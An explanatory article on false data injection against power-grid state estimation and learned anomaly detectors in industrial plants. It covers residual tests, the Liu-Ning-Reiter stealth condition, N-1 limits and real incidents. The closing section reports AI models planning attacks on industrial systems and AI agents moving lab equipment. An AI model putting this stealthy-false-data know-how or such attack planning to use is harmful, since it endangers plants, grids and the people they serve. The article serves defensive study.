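# False sensor data and machine-learning anomaly detectors in power grids and industrial plants

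## How industrial measurements reach controllers, operators and detectors

An industrial control system is the set of sensors, controllers, networks and software that runs a physical process such as a power grid, a water works or a refinery. The people and programs in charge rarely observe the process directly and instead rely on measurements such as tank levels, pressures, voltages and the flow of power along a line. An anomaly detector is a program that reads these measurements and raises an alarm when they depart from what is normal for the process, whether because a pump is failing or an intruder has entered the network. Process industries have monitored plants statistically for decades, as *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) notes, but research now centres on learned detectors, which derive their model of normal operation, or of attacks, from training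 data.

All of this assumes that the measurements are true. In false data injection, an intruder replaces true measurements with false ones before they reach a controller, an operator or a detector. False data can hide a danger, for example by showing a tank as half full when it is about to overflow. It can also simulate a danger that does not exist, so that somebody stops the plant because a half-full tank appears about to overflow. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists both in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology, a category that includes industrial control systems. Many hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves or breakers that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit.

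Intruders have already altered what operators see. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with five other US agencies, describes a group that disrupted controllers and manipulated the data on operators' displays. The targets included local governments, water utilities and energy companies, and some victims suffered operational disruption and financial loss. A detector that reads the same data is about as vulnerable to this manipulation as an operator reading a screen.

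### From the sensor to the screen

In a water tank, a sensor measures the level and sends the value to a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer near the equipment. The controller compares the level with a target, called the set point, and opens or closes a valve accordingly. This changes the level, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats. According to NIST, cycle times for such loops range from milliseconds to minutes. The loop runs without human involvement unless someone changes the set point.

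The reading also goes to a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers data from many controllers into one control centre. Its server polls the field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. The server compares each value with an acceptable range, shows it on the operator's screen, and stores it in an archive called the historian. An anomaly detector commonly takes its data live from the SCADA system or later from the historian.

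Measurements of the flow on a transmission line take a similar route over a longer distance. Devices in a substation, such as protective relays, take the measurements, and a remote terminal unit collects them. The control centre polls that unit over fibre, radio, telephone line or satellite. Relays can also act on their own measurements without waiting for the control centre. The control centre checks the incoming data for consistency using state estimation, which computes the most likely condition of the grid from many redundant, noisy measurements.

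The controller uses each measurement and also sends it to the supervisory system, so who receives a false value depends on where the error enters. A level reading that becomes false between the sensor and the controller affects the control loop and everything above it. If the reading becomes false between the controller and the supervisory system, the valve still responds to the true level, and only the people and programs higher up use the false one.

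Engineers describe this arrangement with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into numbered levels. The tank's sensor and valve are at level 0, the controller at level 1, the supervisory system and the operator's screen at level 2, the historian at level 3, and the company's business networks at levels 4 and 5. Machine-learning models can run at almost any level above 0. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, mentions small pre-trained models inside some modern controllers, models that check supervisory data for early signs of equipment trouble, and anomaly detection on business networks that combines plant data with office data.

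A detector inside a controller receives readings after a single hop, but only from its own part of the plant. A detector that works from the historian can compare readings across the whole plant, but it depends on every device and link that carried the data there.

### Why most equipment takes readings on trust

Most receiving devices don't check that a reading came from the right sensor or that nobody changed it on the way, although in principle they could. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) states that most operational technology networks operate without authentication or encryption, and NIST adds that most of the communication protocols have no built-in integrity check. An intruder with access to such a network can "impersonate a device or modify a message in transit" (CISA, quoted by MeriTalk).

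Much of this is due to the age of the protocols and equipment. Designers built the older protocols for reliability, on networks with no outside connection. The equipment stays in service for decades, so anything a plant adds later has to work with it.

But age can't be the whole explanation, because secure versions of common protocols have existed since the early 2000s. CISA interviewed owners and operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy and food to find out why so few use them, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports the answers. Upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the original component. Checking a signature takes computing time, and IEC 61850, a standard for electrical equipment, allows certain protection messages no more than 3 milliseconds from end to end. Operators also worried, reasonably, that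 if a device's digital certificate expired unnoticed, the receiver might drop a critical safety message. If that message were a genuine shutdown command, the security measure would have caused the harm it was meant to prevent.

Some of the reluctance arose because many operators mistakenly assumed that secure communication means encrypting all traffic, which would make faults harder to trace. Encryption keeps data secret, but the protection against false data comes from signing, which proves where a message came from and that nobody has altered it. A plant can sign its messages while leaving them readable. However, a signature doesn't prove that a measurement is correct, since a faulty or tampered sensor can sign a wrong value. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026), a notice from the water sector's security information centre,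 predicts that the industry will be working around insecure protocols for decades.

### The reported process and the real one

Let *x* be the true condition of the process at some moment and *r* the readings that reach the detector. When the data has not been falsified, *r* is a noisy and incomplete measurement of *x*. A typical detector computes a score *s(r)* that grows as the readings look less normal, and raises an alarm when *s(r)* exceeds a threshold. This rule uses only *r*, not *x*, so if a full tank and a half-full tank produce exactly the same readings, the detector produces the same result for both, regardless of how much training data or computing power it has.

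*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) assumes that controllers report to a supervisory system, which feeds the detector, and that an intruder controls some of the reports before they reach the detector. The paper cites Stuxnet, the malware that altered the speed of nuclear centrifuges while supplying false readings to conceal the change.

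The defender benefits because *r* normally contains many readings linked by physics. Water that enters a tank must raise its level or leave through an outlet. An intruder who changes the level reading but not the flow readings creates a contradiction that a detector can find. How much the detector can find depends on what the plant measures. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit by Cho and colleagues of 36 physical attacks recorded at SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. Consistency rules derived from the plant's data flagged only 13 to 16 of them. The rules missed the attacks on stages without meters and those that stayed within the normal noise.

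A detector can also use evidence from outside the process, such as network messages or the activity of programs on the plant's computers. *ProvICS* (2026) points out that several widely used research datasets, including SWaT, record only the physical side. Its baseline test covered 32 labelled phases of simulated intrusions. Detection from physical data alone caught 17 phases, compared with 22 from network messages alone and 24 from records of computer activity. Physical data is at a slight disadvantage in this comparison because an intrusion has stages at which nothing in the plant has moved yet, but the results show how much of an intrusion can pass without a visible trace in the sensor readings.

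### Evasion, poisoning and what the intruder knows

An intruder can interfere with a learned detector during training or after deployment, the two stages NIST (2025) distinguishes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Evasion deceives a trained detector through the data it reads while running, without changing the detector itself. In the tank example, a false level reading today would be evasion. Poisoning corrupts the data used to train or retrain the detector, so that it misjudges what is normal from then on. An intruder could do this to the tank's detector by putting false readings in the archive from which engineers will train next year's model.

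Researchers also sort attacks by how much the intruder knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the detector, including its training data and internal structure, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it. A grey-box attacker falls in between, and might know the type of model but not its parameters. White-box assumptions are very strong, but researchers make them mainly because, as NIST explains, they test a system against the worst case.

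In much of the machine-learning literature, a black-box attacker can submit inputs to the model and see its outputs. Erba and colleagues rule this out for industrial systems, because each trial input might set off the alarm. Their black-box intruder knows the general detection scheme and that it uses deep learning, but gets no feedback from the detector. This intruder may still have observed a great deal of plant data, so they describe separately what the intruder knows about the detector and which sensor readings the intruder can observe or change. Access to readings matters at least as much as knowledge of the detector, because even perfect knowledge is of limited use to someone who can alter only one reading out of eighty.

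### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Almost every result on detectors is calculated from four counts. In an invented example, a detector examines 10,000 samples, each a snapshot of the plant's readings, and 100 of them were taken during an attack.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacked samples | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Normal samples | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

- **Recall** is the share of attacked samples that the detector flags: 70 / 100 = 0.70.
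- **False-alarm rate** is the share of normal samples that it flags: 99 / 9,900 = 0.01, or 1%.
- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are real: 70 / (70 + 99) ≈ 0.41.
- **F1 score** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.41 × 0.70 / (0.41 + 0.70) ≈ 0.52. Where a detector sorts samples into several classes, macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores over the classes.

At one sample a minute, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 14 false alarms on a day without attacks. CISA warns that such errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks, so a recall figure is of little use without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. NIST identifies keeping both false alarms and missed attacks very low as a specific difficulty of using machine learning for anomaly detection.

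Another weakness of precision and F1 is that they depend on how common attacks are in the test. Suppose only 10 of the 10,000 samples came from an attack, and the detector kept the same recall and false-alarm rate. It would flag 7 attacked samples and about 100 normal ones, so precision would drop to about 0.07 and F1 to about 0.12. Attacks are much rarer in real plants than in test datasets, so a detector with a high F1 score on a dataset can still raise far more false alarms than real ones in service.

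Recall also depends on what the researchers count. If an attack lasts 100 samples and the detector flags one of them, recall is 1% by samples and 100% by attacks. The 17 out of 32 in *ProvICS* is a count of attack phases, so its recall of 0.53 can't be compared with one computed sample by sample. According to *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, reviews of the field complain that test procedures differ enough to make published scores hard to compare.

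These measures show only whether the detector flagged the samples that the researchers had labelled as attacked, not whether the process was in danger. If an intruder fakes an overflow and the detector raises an alarm, that counts as a successful detection. But the operator may take the alarm as confirmation of the overflow and stop the plant, as the intruder intended.

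## Why a grid's consistency check can miss coordinated errors

Power grids have used this kind of consistency check since the 1970s as part of state estimation. Engineers can write the check down exactly, so they can calculate which errors it will miss.

The state of a grid is the set of voltages at its buses, the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet. Each bus has a voltage magnitude and a phase angle, which measures how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of or behind that of a reference bus. Together, the magnitudes and angles determine the power on every line. Conventional supervisory systems don't measure the angles, so software works them out from readings of power and voltage.

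Much of a control centre's other software depends on the state estimate. Contingency analysis uses it to predict what would happen if a line or generator failed, and other programs use it to decide how much each power station should produce. *State Estimation Advancements Enabled by Synchrophasor Technology* (Farantatos, 2015) gives the usual interval between estimates as 30 seconds to 3 minutes. PJM, a large US grid operator, runs its estimator every minute and gets a solution well over 98% of the time, according to *Lecture 18* of a Texas A&M University course (Overbye, 2019). The estimator at MISO, another US operator, covered 54,433 buses in 2015.

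### From readings to an estimate

The simplest version of the method assumes that every reading depends linearly on the state:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

- ***z*** is the list of *m* readings that reach the control centre (the *r* of the previous section).
- ***x*** is the list of *n* state variables, which are unknown.
- ***H*** is a table of numbers with *m* rows and *n* columns. Each row describes how one reading depends on the state. The control centre calculates *H* from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines.
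- ***e*** is the list of measurement errors. The method assumes that they are random, follow a normal distribution and average zero, and that the standard deviation σᵢ of each meter's error is known.

There must be at least as many readings as state variables, and normally there are many more. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, use 68 readings for 27 state variables on a small test grid and 591 readings for 235 on a larger one. Because of the noise, no single state fits all the readings perfectly. The estimator therefore looks for the state with the smallest total mismatch, *J*:

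*J*(*x*) = Σ [(*z*ᵢ − (*Hx*)ᵢ) / σᵢ]²

Here (*Hx*)ᵢ is the value that meter *i* would show, without noise, if the grid were in state *x*. Dividing by σᵢ gives accurate meters more influence: a meter with half the standard deviation of another counts four times as much. This is the weighted least-squares method, and for a linear model one formula gives the answer:

*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*

The hat on *x̂* marks an estimate, ᵀ means swapping rows and columns, and *W* is a table with the weights 1/σᵢ² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

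### How the residual test sets its threshold

The residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, is the difference between the readings and the values that the estimated state implies. If the readings contradict one another, no state fits them all and the residual is large. The usual test therefore raises an alarm when *J*(*x̂*), the mismatch that remains after the best fit, exceeds a threshold τ.

If the assumptions about the noise hold, *J*(*x̂*) follows a chi-square distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom. The number is *m* − *n* rather than *m* because the estimator has already adjusted *n* values to make the fit as close as possible. Overbye notes that the distribution's mean is *m* − *n* and its standard deviation is √(2(*m* − *n*)). Engineers choose a false-alarm rate α and set the threshold τ so that *J*(*x̂*) exceeds it with probability α when the readings contain only the assumed noise.

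For the small grid in Liu, Wu and Liu's experiments, *m* − *n* is 41, so a normal score is about 41, give or take 9. A 5% false-alarm rate gives a threshold of 56.94. On normal data, the test raised an alarm 4.5% of the time for this grid and 4.4% for the larger one, so the theory predicts the false-alarm rate well, at least on simulated data with the kind of noise it assumes. But 5% is a research setting, and with an estimate every minute it would mean about 72 false alarms a day. Reducing the rate to 1% would raise the threshold to about 65.

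An alarm shows that something is inconsistent, but not which reading is wrong. Software commonly divides each residual by its expected standard deviation and flags the reading with the largest result. It can then remove that reading and estimate again. This handles the accidental errors that occur regularly. Overbye lists failing sensors, flows recorded with the wrong sign, wrong settings and mistakes in the grid model. Readings can also disagree slightly because the supervisory system doesn't read all its meters at the same instant and the grid changes in between.

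The procedure needs redundant readings. Some readings are critical, meaning the estimator could not determine part of the state without them. No other reading can be used to check a critical one, so, as Farantatos points out, the test can't detect an error in it.

### Three meters on one line

Suppose three equally accurate meters measure the same flow, and the true flow is 100 megawatts (MW). The flow is the only unknown, so *H* is a column of three ones and the least-squares estimate is the average of the readings. The table gives the result for correct readings and for errors of 30 MW in one, two or all three meters. The last column is the norm of the residual, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

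| Meters in error | Readings (MW) | Estimate (MW) | Residuals (MW) | Norm |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| None | 100, 101, 99 | 100 | 0, 1, −1 | 1.4 |
| First | 130, 101, 99 | 110 | 20, −9, −11 | 24.5 |
| First and second | 130, 131, 99 | 120 | 10, 11, −21 | 25.7 |
| All three | 130, 131, 129 | 130 | 0, 1, −1 | 1.4 |

If each meter has a standard deviation of 1 MW, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate corresponds to a residual norm of about 2.4. Correct readings pass the check, but a set with one wrong reading fails by a wide margin. The wrong reading also has the largest residual, so the software would remove the faulty meter and recover an estimate of 100.

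With two wrong readings, the alarm still sounds, but the largest residual now belongs to the only accurate meter. Software that removed that meter would be left with the two wrong readings, 130 and 131, which agree closely. Power engineers call these interacting bad measurements. They knew of the problem by the 1980s and developed methods that examine suspect measurements in groups.

When all three meters are wrong by the same 30 MW, the estimate is off by 30 MW too, but the residuals are identical to those of the correct readings, so there is no alarm. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because any threshold low enough to flag the false readings would also flag the correct ones. More accurate meters wouldn't help either if the same error still reached all three readings.

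Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, give a geometric explanation. Each set of three readings can be treated as a point in space. The points where all three readings are equal form a straight line, and the norm of the residual is the distance from the actual readings to that line. An error in one meter moves the point away from the line, but an equal error in all three moves it parallel to the line, so the distance stays the same. A real grid has hundreds or thousands of readings, but the residual still measures only the distance to the set of points that the grid could produce.

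### The result of Liu, Ning and Reiter

The same thing can happen when the meters measure different quantities in different places. In 2009 Liu, Ning and Reiter, in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved it for any grid described by the linear model. Let *a* be the list of errors added to the readings, and suppose that

*a* = *Hc*

for some change *c* in the state. In other words, the errors are exactly the changes in the readings that a real change in the grid would have caused. Then the residual is the same as it was without the errors.

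Adding *Hc* to the readings *z* changes the least-squares estimate *x̂* by exactly *c*. The new residual is therefore (*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*). The *Hc* terms cancel, leaving the original residual, *z* − *Hx̂*. In the three-meter example, *c* is 30.

Every individual residual stays the same, so the more elaborate methods for interacting bad measurements don't help. In a longer version of the work under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) observe that all of these methods first use the size of the residual to decide whether anything is wrong. They credit part of the discovery to Wu and Liu, who in 1989 described errors in the assumed layout of a grid that the residual can't reveal. Their own contribution was to ask what someone could do deliberately.

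The theorem proves only that false data of this kind evades the residual test. Someone might still become suspicious because of information the test doesn't use, such as a steelworks appearing to draw full power during a holiday. The theorem also relies on the strong assumption that the intruder knows *H* and can alter all the readings involved.

Liu, Ning and Reiter tested the idea in simulation on five of the IEEE test systems, which are standard model grids for comparing methods. The five had 9, 14, 30, 118 and 300 buses. They considered an intruder who could reach only certain meters and one who could compromise only a limited number. They report that in both cases false data introduced errors into the estimated state that existing methods did not detect. However, all the simulations used the linear model, and control centres mostly use a more complete one.

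### DC and AC models

The linear model is called the DC model because its equations resemble those of a direct-current circuit, although it describes grids that carry alternating current. It covers only real power, the part that does useful work, and ignores reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment. It also assumes that all voltage magnitudes equal their nominal value, so the state consists only of voltage angles.

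The AC model drops these simplifications. Its state includes the voltage magnitudes, its readings include reactive power, and the relation between them is a nonlinear function: *z* = *h*(*x*) + *e*. The flow of real power on one line shows the difference. If resistance is negligible, the two models give

- AC: *P* = *V*₁*V*₂ sin(θ₁ − θ₂) / *X*
- DC: *P* ≈ (θ₁ − θ₂) / *X*

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the voltage magnitudes at the two ends as fractions of their nominal values, θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles in radians, and *X* is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. With both voltages at their nominal value and an angle difference of 5 degrees, the DC formula is wrong by about 0.1%. At 30 degrees it is almost 5% too high.

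An AC estimator can't use a single formula, so it starts from a guess, calculates how the readings would respond to small changes around that guess, improves the guess and repeats. It still uses the table *H*, but *H* now depends on the state, so the software recalculates it as the guess changes. Sometimes the guesses never converge. Liu, Ning and Reiter mention this problem and the amount of computation as reasons engineers sometimes use the DC model instead.

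False data that fits the DC equations usually doesn't fit the AC ones. A shift in the angles changes both real and reactive power, by amounts that depend on the present voltages. False data based on the DC model changes only the real-power readings, in proportion to the angle shift. The reactive-power and voltage readings still match the old state, so they conflict with the falsified readings and the AC estimator's residual grows. The DC model's linear approximation also gets worse as the error gets larger. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) describes AC estimates as much harder to falsify than DC estimates. Hug and Giampapa (2012), in *Vulnerability Assessment of AC State Estimation*, found both inherent strengths and vulnerabilities in the AC method.

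The two available experiments gave different results on how quickly the contradiction becomes large enough to notice. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, simulated a 14-bus grid with a full AC estimator. False data designed for the DC model kept triggering the chi-square test until the intruder's knowledge of the grid's layout approached 50 to 100%.

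In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) tested real control-centre software with a nonlinear estimator on a virtual network of 27 buses. They assumed an intruder with detailed knowledge of the network and access to equipment at several substations, and measured how far the reading for one line, with a nominal flow of 260 MW, could depart from the true value. When only that reading was false, the software accepted an error of 20 MW but detected and removed the reading once the error exceeded 30 MW. When several readings were false and their errors were coordinated to fit a simplified DC model, the software raised no bad-data alarm at errors of 50, 100 or 150 MW on that line. At 200 MW the estimator failed to reach a solution.

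Teixeira and colleagues were surprised that such a crude approximation worked so well. Part of their disagreement with Hoque and colleagues may come from the different tests used. Hoque and colleagues used a chi-square test matched to the simulated noise, whereas the control-centre software gave all its measurements equal weight and examined the largest normalized residual. A threshold is reliable only if the noise figures used to set it are accurate. It is therefore fair to say that an AC test "in general flagged" DC-based false data, but detection isn't guaranteed in any particular control room.

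The operators in that experiment would have had some warning. As the error grew from zero to 150 MW, the number of warnings from contingency analysis rose from 2 to 27. But these warnings concerned dangers to the grid and did not indicate that the data was false.

The AC model can also miss coordinated errors. If the errors match what the AC equations would give for another state of the grid, the residual doesn't change. Hoque and colleagues confirmed this in simulation for an intruder with exact knowledge of the model. The average chi-square score was 43.6 both with and without the false data, while the estimate of one bus's angle was wrong by 4 degrees. Xiao and Weng conclude that this limit is a property of the measurements and the physics, so no refinement of the residual test can remove it. The AC model makes consistent false data harder to produce, but the test still can't distinguish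 a false state from a true one when both are physically possible.

### Why researchers turned to learned detectors

The residual test checks whether some state of the grid could explain the readings, but not how likely that state is. A flow of 130 MW on the example line is possible, but it would be very unusual if the line had carried between 95 and 105 MW on every similar day for three years. A program trained on that data could flag it.

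This limit made machine learning attractive. *Machine Learning Methods for Attack Detection in the Smart Grid* (2015) reports that learned detectors outperformed methods based on state estimation, both on false data that the residual test detects and on false data that it misses. By 2020 there were enough such detectors for a review, *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks*, which presents them as a response to the limits of the residual test.

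Machine learning doesn't remove the blind spot by itself, because the result depends on what data the detector receives. Hoque and colleagues trained one detector on the residuals of a 14-bus DC model. It flagged 99% of crude changes to the readings but only 7% of changes that fitted the model. Its false-alarm rate was 6%, so it did little better than chance on the consistent changes. A detector trained on the readings themselves, from the same model grid, separated normal data from consistent false data with an average macro-F1 of 0.95. The normal states in this experiment were random rather than taken from a real grid's history, so this score can't be used to predict performance in a control room. But the comparison does show that the readings contained useful evidence missing from the residuals.

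Some learned detectors lose this advantage. Xiao and Weng point out that many still score readings by how well a learned model can reconstruct them. This is a residual test with a learned model in place of the grid equations, and it can have the same weakness.

Detectors trained on examples of attacks can miss types of attack that were not in their training data. Liu, Wu and Liu trained three kinds of detector on normal readings and on false data of the type that Liu, Ning and Reiter described, with one or two state variables shifted by 5%. All three detected new examples of the same type, with F1 scores of at least 0.96. On false data generated by neural networks, which was not used in training, the scores ranged from zero to 0.69.

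## What an intruder would need and whether physical harm follows

Researchers disagree about how far results from simulated grids apply to real ones. Liu, Ning and Reiter, who discovered the residual theorem, acknowledged that its two conditions, knowledge of the grid and control of its measurements, are hard to meet.

### Knowledge of the grid and control of its meters

The intruder must know the grid's current configuration, especially which lines and other equipment are in service. This changes often because crews take equipment out for maintenance every day and other equipment fails unexpectedly. Normally only the power companies' control centres have the current configuration, and the companies restrict access to those buildings. False readings based on an old configuration would not match the current grid, so the residual test might well flag them.

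The intruder must also control the readings, either at the meters or on their way to the state estimator. Many meters are in substations and other places protected against unauthorised entry.

The number of meters an intruder needs to control depends on the aim. On a simulated 300-bus grid with 1,122 meters, controlling 10 of them, under 1%, was usually enough to give one chosen state variable a false value. A false value in the estimate does no damage until someone acts on it. Liu, Ning and Reiter write that the effect depends on how the control centre uses the data, and that staff usually take part in the decisions. They suggest that experienced operators might notice something odd, but they did not test this.

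### How N-1 operation limits the damage

Grid operators already prepare for sudden failures. Under the N-1 rule, a grid with N elements must stay within its limits after losing any one of them, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. If contingency analysis predicts that losing one line would overload another, the dispatch software changes the output of the power stations in advance. This can require more expensive stations, but it leaves spare capacity on the lines.

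False data could cause an overload through the same dispatch software, although changing a reading doesn't itself change the flow on a line. If false readings make demand appear to have moved from one town to another, the software sets the power stations for a pattern of demand that doesn't exist, and a line may end up carrying more than its limit. Earlier research produced such overloads on a 24-bus test grid, using a simplified dispatch model that ignored the N-1 rule.

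Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, tested whether this would still happen on a large grid that followed the rule. They simulated an artificial grid laid out over Texas, with 2,000 buses, 3,210 lines and transformers, and 432 generators. Their first intruder knew the whole network, its demand and its generators, but expected the control centre to use the simplified dispatch model. The intruder's calculations predicted an overload at the hour of highest demand, but in the simulation the flow on the targeted equipment didn't change. The five most heavily loaded lines and transformers all gave similar results.

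The next intruder also knew exactly how the control centre's software worked, including its reserve requirements and how quickly each generator could change its output. Chu and colleagues concede that assuming this much knowledge may be unrealistic, but they wanted to find the worst case. This intruder still could not overload any of the same five lines and transformers while all the grid's equipment was working, even when the false data could change the apparent demand at each bus by up to 90%.

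The grid was more vulnerable after a failure. Without false data, contingency analysis listed 25 lines and transformers that would come within 10% of their limits if a particular other element failed. With false data, 8 of the 25 would have exceeded their limits, mostly by less than 10%. In one case, a line would have carried 112% of its limit after the failure, with four other violations elsewhere. The operators' software showed none of these violations.

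Chu and colleagues argue that an overloaded line takes time to heat up and disconnect, and that operators may repair the original failure first. This argument is convincing for a 2% overload but less so for a 12% one. The overloads were measured against the short-term limit, which was already 15% above the long-term limit in the simulation. The operators also couldn't see the overload, so they would have no special reason to hurry.

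The intruder needed far more access than in the 300-bus example. One attempt on that same line required changing the apparent state of 250 buses, which meant controlling measurements across more than 800 of the grid's 2,000 buses. The least demanding successful attempt still changed the apparent state of 90 buses. A handful of meters may be enough to corrupt one estimate, but causing an overload in these simulations required controlling measurements over a large part of the grid.

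The same team had already published the 8-out-of-25 result with a more worrying interpretation. In *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) emphasised that false data could cause overloads that operators would not see. The two papers differ mainly on the equipment failure that must accompany the false data. In the 2019 paper, the team considered it plausible that a sophisticated intruder could cause the failure, or learn from an insider when one was likely. In the later paper, they argued that an intruder who can disconnect lines could shut down the grid that way and would not need false data.

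The later interpretation seems better supported. An intruder could still wait for the right element to fail by chance, but would have to keep hundreds of false readings consistent with changing demand while waiting. A cruder attempt would be easy to notice. In the 2019 simulation, when false data could change apparent demand by up to 100%, the intruder's calculations finally predicted an overload of about 2% with all equipment working. But the false data also caused contingency analysis to report 24,773 violations.

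These results come from one artificial grid, on which no line or transformer was loaded above 90% before the attack. A grid with less spare capacity could be more vulnerable. The search method also wasn't guaranteed to find the worst false data, so 8 out of 25 is a minimum under the study's assumptions.

The results do not apply to industrial plants either. The N-1 rule works because a grid has other lines and generators that can take over from one that fails. A tank with a single level sensor has no backup for it, so if the tank's controller receives a false reading, protection depends on the plant's safety systems.

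### Harm without an overload

An attack can do harm without causing physical damage. In the Texas simulation, the grid no longer satisfied the N-1 rule, but its operators had every reason to think it did, so they didn't know they had lost their safety margin. Liu, Ning and Reiter count this loss of awareness as a harm because it can help an intruder pursue a further goal.

Faulty monitoring can also be dangerous without an intruder. The blackout of August 2003 happened partly because alarm and monitoring software had failed, so operators didn't realise how bad conditions had become. It affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and Liu, Ning and Reiter cite estimates that it cost the United States alone $4 billion to $10 billion.

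False data can also cost money. Chu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it changed local electricity prices or raised the cost of running the grid. The N-1 rule does little to prevent this, because a dispatch can keep every line within its limits and still use the wrong power stations. These studies are also simulations, and Chu and colleagues' criticism of simplified dispatch models may apply to some of them.

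Once operators learn that some readings are false, they can't rely on the correct ones either, because they don't know which are which. They may have to send people to read gauges and turn valves by hand. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisation could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security*).

### What intruders have done so far

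Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of false readings accompanying physical damage. It damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran, and the false readings gave the damage more time to accumulate but didn't cause it.

In December 2015 intruders entered the networks of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers remotely. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours, until crews restored it by operating equipment by hand. In December 2016 intruders sent switching commands to a transmission substation and cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Neither power cut depended on deceiving a state estimator. Chu and colleagues mention the Ukrainian case as a reason to take false data seriously, but it better fits their other argument, that intruders who can open the breakers don't need to mislead the dispatch software.

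The attacks on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 were also direct. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), from the national computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, describes more than 30 wind and solar farms that lost communication with the grid operator. The operator could no longer control them remotely, but they kept generating electricity. The attackers also tried to destroy data at a heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers, but security software on the plant's computers blocked the attempt.

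According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), an attack that month shut down the steam turbine and water treatment system at a smaller heat and power plant. The attack briefly interrupted electricity and heat production, but the operators reacted quickly and the 50,000 residents who depend on the plant kept their heating.

CERT Polska describes the aim of these attacks as purely destructive. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers disabled the units that report measurements and did not use them to send false ones. The incident still weakens one of Liu, Ning and Reiter's reassurances, because physically protecting a substation doesn't help much if an intruder can reach its equipment through a network, as happened at more than 30 sites. Supplying consistent false readings from all those sites would have been much harder than disabling the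 units.

The clearest recent use of false data is the manipulation of operators' displays in the United States, which the FBI and its partner agencies attribute to an Iranian-affiliated group. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) dates the start of the activity to March 2026 or earlier.

American water utilities suffered a series of attacks in the summer of 2026. State officials said that one attack targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota in late July (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). By 3 August, reports of attacks had come from at least seven states (Miller, 2026, *Attacks on water systems could disrupt services for consumers*). Federal and state authorities were still investigating on 20 August, and Jones (2026) writes in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that the suspects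 were groups linked to Iran.

No grid or plant attack of 2025 or 2026 is publicly known to have deceived a learned detector. This is weak evidence that such deception is rare, because public accounts seldom mention whether the victim had a learned detector, and a deceived detector raises no alarm, so the victim might never find out. The lack of known cases does suggest that intruders have had easier options. Forescout, a security company, notes that the attacks on internet-connected controllers at US water facilities disrupted operations without sophisticated techniques.

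### AI and the expertise needed to attack

Industrial equipment is specialised, which discouraged attackers for a long time. Help Net Security regards knowledge of the industrial process as the main remaining barrier to serious damage, since attackers can already reach many controllers. In 2026, several companies tested how much of this expertise AI models can supply. All of them sell security products or services, so they have some interest in alarming results, but they published measurements.

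Frenos, a cybersecurity company, gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to plan attacks on industrial systems. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that the tests included 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in 18% to 32%. The best American model with freely available weights succeeded in 5% of attempts, and the best foreign one in 36%. Frenos didn't name the models, and it tested only planning, but its technology chief said the setup was fairly simple and a better one could have improved the results.

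Booz Allen, a consulting firm and government contractor, went beyond planning and tested AI models in its isolated laboratory. According to Townsend's *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026), the models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. Starting from a compromised device at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. The systems were unfamiliar to the models, which adapted when something blocked them. This is the strongest evidence that AI can replace some specialist knowledge, although a laboratory has no staff trying to keep a real plant running.

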